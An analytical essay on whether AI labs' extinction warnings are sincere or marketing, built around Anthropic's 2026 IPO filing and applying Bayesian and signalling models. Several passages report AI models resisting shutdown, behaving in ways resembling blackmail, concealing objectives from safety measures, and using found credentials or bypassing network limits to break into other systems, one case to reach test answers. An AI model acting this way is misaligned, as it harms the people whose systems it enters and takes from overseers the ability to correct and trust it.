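- AI systems could act harmfully "independently and at scale without human intervention", whether because their goals differ from what people intended or because they try to preserve themselves.
- Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical, biological or other weapons.
- AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
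- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.
- Claude increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work or tamper with the training of later models.
- A catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry has the capacity to cover.

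Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the disclosure that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

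Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of such filings. But Mowshowitz (2026), who has followed the company for years, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both reactions make sense, because the risk factors were extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Amodei and his staff say elsewhere.

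The section's length also attracted attention. Mills counted 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum used 50,400, though few people fear that the quantum computers it makes will cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section concerned ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff and paying for some $750 billion of computing power that the company had committed to buy. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic did describe such harms, but mainly as things that could damage its business, which is what risk factors are meant to cover.

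### Investors

A frightening account of AI implies that the technology is powerful and, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* pointed out in March 2026, that only a few companies can build it safely. Investors may draw both conclusions. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. The article then immediately mentions that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told an audience of communications specialists that such talk was "part fundraising", with some self-justification and probably a little ego.

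Nine months later, investors valued Anthropic at almost four times as much. AP's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that 980 million shares would be sold at $83. It sold about 956 million of these itself, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes strong demand for the offering, which was the largest IPO ever.

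Investors who could read about blackmail, weapons and extinction in the prospectus paid more than the company had first asked. The warnings evidently did not put them off, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's growth would have excited investors even if Amodei had never mentioned danger. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects the main figures from press reports. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

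The price still depended heavily on expectations about the future. At $1.5 trillion, it was about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect AI to become far more capable and useful, and a warning about superhuman AI could strengthen that expectation. Anthropic also encouraged it with optimistic claims, telling investors that AI would transform the economy more than industrialization or electricity had and might bring cures for major diseases within reach.

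Anthropic's S-1 filing is modest evidence that fear does not attract investors. It puts the benefits of AI in its introduction and describes the threat of extinction as a concern that people have raised. The evidence is only modest because lawyers discourage dramatic language. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, saw more of a sales pitch in the founders' letter to shareholders, which presents the company as a way to obtain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. She judged that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential was in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

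A comparison with SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic in AI, helps a little. SpaceX held the previous record for an initial public offering, and its risk factors took up 38 pages against Anthropic's 93. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet access, but investors clearly don't need 93 pages of risk factors to buy a company's shares.

A better test would measure how a company's value changed immediately after a warning. Mowshowitz does something similar with revenue, noting that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when its third-quarter figure came out. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for warnings. The effect of a warning would be difficult to measure well because Anthropic often announces a danger and a more capable model on the same day, as it did with Mythos.

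### Customers

A warning about cyberattacks can create demand for defence, and Anthropic was offering organizations help against a threat it had announced itself. Its forecast that rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months gave those organizations a reason to hurry. Glasswing's expansion shows that many organizations wanted Mythos, but not how much money the programme made, or whether members joined because of the warning or because the model found real flaws in their software.

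Restricting a product can also make it more desirable, as with luxury handbags. If this happened with Mythos, Anthropic probably benefited mainly through its other models, since most customers could not buy Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports suggestive data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos.

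The timing fits, but overtaking a rival usually takes more than a month. Businesses were also spending heavily on Claude for practical reasons, and one consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in a month. The customers in the article worried about the bill. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential."

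Later in the year, Anthropic's sales tracked its products more closely than the warnings. The warnings intensified in September, when Coxon resigned and Amodei said that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Yet Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to several Claude models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI, and perhaps the season. September was only one month of the quarter, and growth might have been slower still without the warnings, but no surge in sales is visible.

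A reputation for caution may attract more customers than fear. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and a bank or hospital could reasonably prefer a supplier that thinks about what might go wrong. When Anthropic weakened one of its main safety commitments as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this reputation a "veneer of safety" that the company had used to market itself while neglecting ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. If she is right that the commitment was marketing, Anthropic seems to have decided that keeping up with its rivals mattered more.

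### Recruits

Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom could earn a fortune at any of them. A lab that says the work may decide the fate of humanity can also offer them a mission. In the best-documented example, Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. After leaving, he still thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead.

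His resignation also suggests that people who join a company because they believe its warnings may leave for the same reason. When he resigned, he urged researchers at the labs to consider what the next few years would feel like, and Fortune (2026) reports that he called on others to follow him. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks, as most companies do. No lab appears to have published figures on how many people apply, accept and leave because of the warnings, which would be needed to tell whether warnings help recruitment overall.

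### What the warnings cost

Frightening people about AI can make them less willing to buy it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in March 2026, only 26% viewed AI positively, and 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Several heads of AI companies told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Walker thinks the companies are partly to blame. He points out that Apple did not launch the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy people's attention spans. While OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about their security tools, he received an email from ChatGPT suggesting he use it to draft "a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting.

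It is unclear how many sales the warnings have lost AI companies. Walker cites Quinnipiac University surveys in which opinions of AI worsened even as more people used it. People also have other reasons to dislike AI, including cheating, bad advice and the electricity it uses. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres could hurt its business, but the complaints it listed were about land, water and power. Public fear also matters less to Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, than to a company that depends on consumers.

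Political hostility has been more expensive. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that customers might delay or abandon purchases however the case ended.

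The direct cause of these consequences was Anthropic's refusal of a customer's terms, and a company can issue warnings without refusing any customer. But the refusal and the warnings came from the same view of AI, and a company that had invented its fears for commercial gain would probably have taken the military's money. Releasing more powerful models added to the political risk. A few days after Fable 5 came out, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the problem was the government's power to shut it down.

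A company that withholds a new model also gives up sales when the model is most valuable. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. By keeping Mythos off general sale from April to June, Anthropic missed about a third of the period in which a new model earns most. The real loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic went on selling its other models and might have struggled to serve Mythos to everybody anyway, having admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by holding back GPT-2, because it had no business to lose.

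### Profiting from reassurance

Some company leaders have a financial interest in calming fears about AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that executives who make such claims have a "God complex". He has also argued that Americans' distrust of AI is helping China get ahead in innovation. Nvidia sells chips to companies on every side of this argument. It gains when they build more data centres, and it would lose if public fear led governments to limit how many they build or where Nvidia can sell.

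Huang could be right about jobs, and his financial interest is no more a reason to dismiss his arguments than Amodei's is. But that interest undermines the simple version of the marketing theory, which treats warnings as suspect because they are profitable and denials as honest. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, takes a third position. He accepts that AI will severely disrupt society but argues that Americans should tolerate the disruption because the military needs the technology, which Palantir sells.

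Huang also said the warnings were making it harder for the industry to hire, which is the opposite of the claim that they attract recruits. No public data supports either claim.

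## What a warning from an interested speaker is worth as evidence

Nobody has measured how much the warnings earn or cost AI companies, so people mostly argue about motives. Critics treat a company's warning as a sales pitch, and defenders reply that the speakers believe what they say. To judge how likely the danger is, a listener needs to estimate how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. The speaker's motive is relevant only because it affects that estimate.

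### The case that the warnings are a sales pitch

The best versions of the argument involve no accusation of lying. In *The extinction pitch*, Seymour (2026) accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Jacobin had published the essay two days earlier as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), with a harsher summary, according to which insiders who give such warnings mean that their work "demands unprecedented investment".

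Seymour asks why people would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and answers that the risk is their justification, because they expect less careful people to build it if they don't. OpenAI's founders used such fears in 2015 to justify competing with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. For people who reason this way, a higher estimate of the danger makes it more urgent that the right company builds it first, and is never a reason to stop funding the work.

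Serazio points out that an open letter in March 2023 warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" in much the same terms as Coxon used in 2026. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI between the two warnings, and the business model is still speculative. Serazio thinks the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the finances have become more precarious.

The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar case in Undark in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He knew many of the signatories and thought most were sincere, but he also wrote, "Doomsaying is great marketing." Business leaders who hear that AI might end the world may not expect to die soon, but they may well fear falling behind competitors that use it. Calo also suspected that companies found a distant threat cheaper to deal with than present harms. They could respond to extinction risk with white papers,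 workshops and donations, whereas fixing biased systems or compensating displaced workers would be expensive.

These arguments show that a sincere warning could be good for business, but they offer little evidence that it has been. Seymour points out that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" the companies' valuations, which is weaker than saying they helped. Serazio's own research fits the theory poorly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies' ads offer to organize book clubs and help children write fan letters. Serazio could answer that commercials are for consumers and warnings are for investors, but that would cast doubt on the claim that extinction talk sells email assistants.

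Seymour also argues that the danger itself is a fantasy. Engineers train a language model to reduce the gap between its predictions and the correct answers. Researchers may say that the model has goals because this helps them predict its behaviour. Seymour thinks they then forget that this is a figure of speech and treat the goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He thinks a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own.

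Seymour's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had relaxed their usual safeguards. The models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the answers to their test and broke into it. Seymour writes that they did what OpenAI had told them to do and that "Nothing went rogue". But OpenAI had restricted their network access, and they got round the restrictions to attack another company. Software that does this is dangerous whether or not it has goals in the philosophical sense. In any case, this part of the essay has to be judged on the evidence about AI, and showing that OpenAI enjoyed the publicity would not make it any truer.

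### Are researchers outside the companies just as worried?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He gives three reasons, the first being that AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned as experts with such ties.

The best evidence comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though about two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Alexander cites the 2024 survey, which had 1,580 respondents, most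 of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

People who worry about AI might be keener to answer such a survey. Grace and her colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, though nobody can compare the respondents' opinions with those of people who never replied. Grace ran the survey in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she defends the method. The first survey came six years before ChatGPT, when far less money depended on the answers.

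The surveys do not show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, and Alexander cites no comparison of the two groups. The question he quotes also has no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the next decade, so someone could agree with the academics and still think Hubinger far too pessimistic.

Some outsiders expect slower progress than the companies do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected predictions from a panel of experts for the Forecasting Research Institute, and the vast majority were for much slower progress than lab leaders suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence. This is evidence that the leaders exaggerate, but only if the panel was right. The experts disagreed widely with one another and were quite unsure of their own forecasts.

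Academics have some stake in the matter too. Calo pointed out that talk of extinction makes AI scientists' work look important, and many academics have worked for the companies or might like to. Alexander writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company in 2023, but he also reports that Hinton quit a job at Google that year. His claim is better supported for Bengio. He adds that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. A listener who trusts only people without a financial interest therefore cannot count LeCun's view against Bengio's.

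In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is hard to explain as salesmanship, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for their skills.

So Alexander's first reply is only partly right. A large share of researchers outside the companies see a serious chance of catastrophe, so the companies could not have invented the worry. But the surveys give little support to the short timelines that make company warnings so alarming.

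### What Dario Amodei said in 2013

Alexander's second reply is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei debated how to deal with superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation recorded in 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organizations would cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field.

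That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes The New Yorker's account of a presentation in which Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly responded, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

All this makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude. That counts against blunt versions of the marketing argument, such as Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), whose full title gives profit as the motive. It doesn't count against Seymour's or Serazio's arguments, because neither of them thinks the fear is fake.

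Someone who began warning about AI sincerely can still use the warnings commercially later. Amodei could have believed in the danger in 2013 and noticed ten years later that investors liked hearing about it. He could also have benefited without noticing. Many people were worried about superintelligence in 2013. Some concluded that nobody should build it, and others that they should build it first. Investors had reason to give billions only to the second group, so its members came to run large companies and their warnings make the news. Even if everyone is honest, then, the warnings we hear most often are the ones that fit a business plan. The exchange between Hedley and Brockman is a small example. Hedley thought the danger called for cooperation, and Brockman wanted to know how that would help OpenAI win.

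Sam Altman's statements are harder to interpret. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an interview in November 2023, when OpenAI was selling products to millions of people, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If warnings help sell AI, he should have become gloomier as he had more to sell. A cynic can reply that he used fear to attract founders and donors, then stopped when it might scare customers and regulators. He may also have changed his mind. The cynical explanation could fit almost anything he said, so his statements are weak evidence for it.

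### Would it make sense as a plot?

Alexander's third reply is that if the warnings were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors develop a similar point in more detail. They reconstruct the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, then ask whether such talk has the effects critics attribute to it, including more hype and investment.

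Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people worry. They also doubt that companies would choose to frighten people, since frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation. Executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks.

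Attention to one danger need not distract from another. Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and that organizations working on it kept their funding.

One of these co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He therefore has an interest in people taking extinction risk seriously. That is no reason to reject the paper's arguments, which readers can check without trusting him.

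The argument about investment is sound, but "no evidence" here mostly means that nobody has done the study. The argument about strategy is better. Other technology companies had AI to sell and did not use fear to sell it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that worries about an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. But their companies already earned billions from advertising and shopping, while a young lab could offer investors only its future prospects, so talk of enormously powerful AI could benefit the lab even if it did not benefit Amazon. These examples weaken the claim that Big Tech as a whole promotes doom, but they do not settle why the labs do.

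Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the public's dislike of AI suggest that warning about AI does real harm to the companies that do it, and companies that thought only about money might well keep quiet. But a company could still have planned to use warnings as hype, even if the plan was foolish. Like the previous reply, this one also addresses only the claim that the hype was planned, and sincere warnings can impress investors without anyone planning it.

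### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes it possible to say how much all this matters. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real.

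Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were real. Scientists make mistakes, so she would also warn with probability 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so her warning raises the listener's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

Now suppose the speaker runs a company that benefits from warnings. He would still warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, but the benefit raises the probability of a false warning from 0.3 to 0.8. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.125, and the warning raises the listener's estimate only from 10% to 11%. If the scientist then gives the same warning and reached her view independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 3, as before, and arrives at 27%.

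An act can be stronger evidence than a statement. Suppose someone makes a sacrifice so large that people in her position would make it with probability 0.3 if the danger were real, and only 0.03 if it were not. That act alone would raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 53%.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
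|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested scientist warns | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| A company head who gains from warning warns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Both warn, independently | 0.81 | 0.24 | 3.375 | 27% |
| Someone takes a costly step | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they make it clearer what Seymour and Alexander disagree about. Critics think AI companies would be warning us even if there were no danger. If they are right, the numbers in the third column should be close to those in the second. In his replies, Alexander argues that the third-column numbers should be lower.

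Proof that a speaker is sincere strengthens his warning as evidence less than he might hope. Someone who became convinced of a danger in 2013 would probably warn about it in 2026 whether it was real or not, because he would sincerely believe in it either way. His warning is informative only if he would have stopped worrying had the evidence gone the other way. This makes warnings from people who changed their minds better evidence than warnings from people who were always worried. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building the technology before they became alarmed in 2023, so whatever persuaded them must have been strong enough to overcome their wish to think well of their life's work. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The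 timing is the more informative part of his warning, since he has worried about the general danger for years.

The worth of a warning also depends on what the speaker has witnessed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, firmly rejects Coxon's forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but defends him against attacks on his character. Marcus points out that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years and could testify to what people there think. Coxon's post is therefore good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

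### Suspicion is not evidence of safety

In the example, the company head's warning became almost worthless as evidence, but it did not lower the listener's estimate of the danger, which rose from 10% to 11%. Even if the company had been equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the estimate would have stayed at 10%. A suspected motive can make a warning uninformative, and the listener must then rely on their prior belief and other evidence.

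Critics often go further than this. The title of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is a flat denial, and its summary calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Even if the industry did impose the story, that would not show that the story is false. The story is also older than the industry. According to Swoboda and colleagues, in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could improve their own intelligence.

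Calo was more careful in 2023, because he gave a separate reason for thinking the risk was low. He saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could get around every attempt to contain it. This was the right sort of argument, though it looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. Someone can also distrust the people giving a warning and still agree with them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that private companies are too ruthless to be trusted with AI and that AI could be catastrophic.

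A warning is evidence of safety in the unusual case where the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is not real. That could happen if a company would hide any danger it knew to be real. For example, a seller might mention a danger with probability 0.1 if it were real, because the lawyers would object, and with probability 0.4 if it were not, because admitting to a harmless problem makes a company look responsible. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, so hearing the warning should reduce a 10% estimate that the danger is real to about 3%.

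Some sellers hide real dangers. In 1954, American tobacco companies ran newspaper advertisements saying they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they kept disputing the link with cancer for decades after their own scientists had accepted it. A tobacco company would have called cigarettes safe whether or not they were, so its reassurance gave customers no evidence of safety.

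AI companies do not fit this pattern well on extinction. If they did, they would keep quiet about a real danger, but they talk about it constantly. Coxon even claims that they understate it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. If he is right, the public warnings are milder than what the speakers believe, which is the opposite of hype. But outsiders cannot check private conversations, and Coxon wants readers to be alarmed.

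The pattern may fit other harms better. Swoboda and colleagues mention a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made to American regulators in 2024, alleging that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise danger would have little reason to silence its staff. But a company might talk freely about a distant catastrophe while concealing a defect that could soon get it sued, so its openness about catastrophe doesn't show that it has no such defects to hide.

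### Cheap talk

Economists have studied when a listener can believe a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. They use "cheap talk" to mean statements that a speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can check. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved that cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough.

In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for the size of a danger, and every value is equally likely. Only the speaker knows the value. The listener wants the response to match the danger, but the speaker wants it somewhat stronger, say 0.1 higher.

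The speaker cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would add 0.1 to each. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, and the speaker would add more to compensate, until the figures meant nothing. But the speaker can credibly send a vaguer message, which in this example is only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The listener then responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

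The speaker has no reason to lie about this. If the true danger is 0.3, the speaker would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15, the response to "low", and 0.65, the response to "high". If the danger is any smaller, the speaker prefers the response to "low", and if it is any larger, the response to "high". "High" covers a much wider range than "low" because a speaker who leans towards alarm uses it more readily. As the two sides' preferred responses move further apart, the speaker can convey less, and once the gap reaches 0.25, no message is believable.

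A listener who applied this model to AI would not treat Amodei's figure of 25% as a measurement, though it might still be good evidence that he thinks the danger is high rather than low. Under the model, asking interested speakers for more precise probabilities also seems misguided, because the listener cannot trust the extra precision.

AI warnings differ from the model because listeners do not know which way the speaker leans. A lab may want investors to think its models are immensely powerful and regulators to think they are under control. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker who would like to mislead two audiences in opposite directions can be more believable when it has to tell both the same thing, because the temptations can cancel out. A public statement that a model is dangerous may please investors but invites regulators to intervene, so a company has some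 reason to get it right. This works only if both reactions matter to the company, and a company that expects no regulation can exaggerate freely.

### Costly signals

Speakers can escape these limits by giving something up. In 1973, Michael Spence explained how this works using job applicants whose ability employers cannot see. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. Completing a course takes effort equivalent to losing 0.75 for an able worker and 1.5 for anyone else. If employers pay 2 to people who have completed the course and 1 to everybody else, only able workers enrol, because the extra 1 in pay outweighs their effort but not that of other workers. Employers can therefore trust the certificate even if the course taught nothing useful.

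The certificate works because it costs more for people who would be lying. If it cost everybody 1.5, nobody would take the course, and if it cost everybody 0.75, everybody would. So the size of a sacrifice is a poor guide to its value as evidence. Resigning or delaying the training of a model is evidence that the speaker believes in the danger only if someone who did not believe in it would have been much less likely to do the same. A researcher who was about to leave anyway gives up little by adding a warning, and a company that is short of computing power loses little by announcing a pause.

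Spence's argument also helps explain why employees who believe the warnings don't all quit, a question Seymour says people naturally ask. In the numerical example, someone in the speaker's position takes the costly step with probability 0.3 if the danger is real, so most people would not take it even then. They may have families to support, or think they can do more good from inside. Learning that one such person has stayed has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.97, so it lowers a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real only from 10% to about 7%. One resignation would change that estimate much more.

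### Speakers who copy one another

In the table, the listener could multiply the two likelihood ratios because the scientist had reached her conclusion independently. If she had only read the company head's warning and repeated it, she would have done so whether or not the danger was real. Her warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should stay at 11% rather than rising to 27%.

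The mistake grows quickly with the number of speakers. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 10% chance to more than 99.9%. If nine of the speakers were repeating the tenth, the ten warnings should raise it only to 25%. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so treating each signature as an independent warning would greatly overstate the evidence.

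The people who warn about AI are closely connected. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. In his 2017 podcast interview, Amodei said OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, and he had been debating Yudkowsky four years before that. Alexander uses this history to show that Amodei is sincere, and it does. But it also shows that three of the best-known people to give warnings had been discussing the subject with each other or their colleagues for years. Stronger evidence that they shared these concerns early on therefore makes their agreement today count for less.

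A researcher who hears an argument, looks for flaws and then accepts it provides some evidence that the argument is sound, because she could have rejected it. Her agreement is weaker evidence than if she had reached the conclusion independently, but stronger than if she had merely repeated it. Surveys of thousands of researchers are useful partly because they include people who never moved in the same circles, although most of them will also have encountered the famous arguments and warnings.

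Critics of the warnings also copy one another. Seymour begins with Lee Vinsel's definition of criti-hype, Serazio and Calo both infer that warnings of extinction are marketing, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* accused the industry of holding the public to ransom. A reader who finds the same argument in five magazines has still heard only one argument.

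## How the public responds to warnings from companies and experts

Experiments since the 1950s suggest that many people informally do something like calculating a likelihood ratio when they hear a warning. They look for other reasons the speaker might have given it, and they believe it less if they find one. They also judge speakers by things that have little to do with the evidence, such as how much electricity the speaker uses at home.

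### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could be persuasive. Participants read an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly uses the experiment to illustrate how people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

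The finding is harder to apply to AI companies than to a tobacco company that admits cigarettes cause cancer, because listeners disagree about where the AI companies' interests lie. A warning from Dario Amodei will sound like an admission to someone who assumes that frightening customers is bad for business, but like a sales pitch to someone who has read that predictions of doom help sell AI. So the theory that warnings are marketing can make them less persuasive even if it is false, because people respond to the motive they suspect.

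A speaker may also be honest but have a distorted view of the facts, or know the facts and misreport them. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken called these knowledge bias and reporting bias, and tested how people respond to each in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river near a small town in the American West. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he had been affiliated with environmental interests, and others that he had been affiliated with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either the company's workers or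 a group of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

Participants thought the environmentalists' old ally was sincere but found him less persuasive than the candidate from industry, because they thought his background had distorted his view. When they learned that he was telling an audience what it wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere and again found him unpersuasive.

People suspect AI researchers of both kinds of bias. Critics who call the warnings "fear-based marketing" are alleging reporting bias, and Amodei's record of worrying about AI since 2013 is a good answer to them. Others complain that the people giving these warnings have spent years talking mostly to each other. This is an accusation of knowledge bias, and a long record of worrying strengthens it. If the experiment is a guide, Jacob Coxon could convince everybody that he is sincere and still change few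 minds.

A loss of credibility doesn't always make a speaker less persuasive. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. Following Chaiken, she also assumed that people judge a message by its source mainly when the topic doesn't involve them much. If that is right, the speaker's identity should matter more for warnings about extinction, which feels remote to most people, than for warnings about their jobs. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland theorized that a message very far from a listener's opinion changes that opinion little or not at all, so some people may reject extinction warnings even from a speaker with strong reasons to deny the risk.

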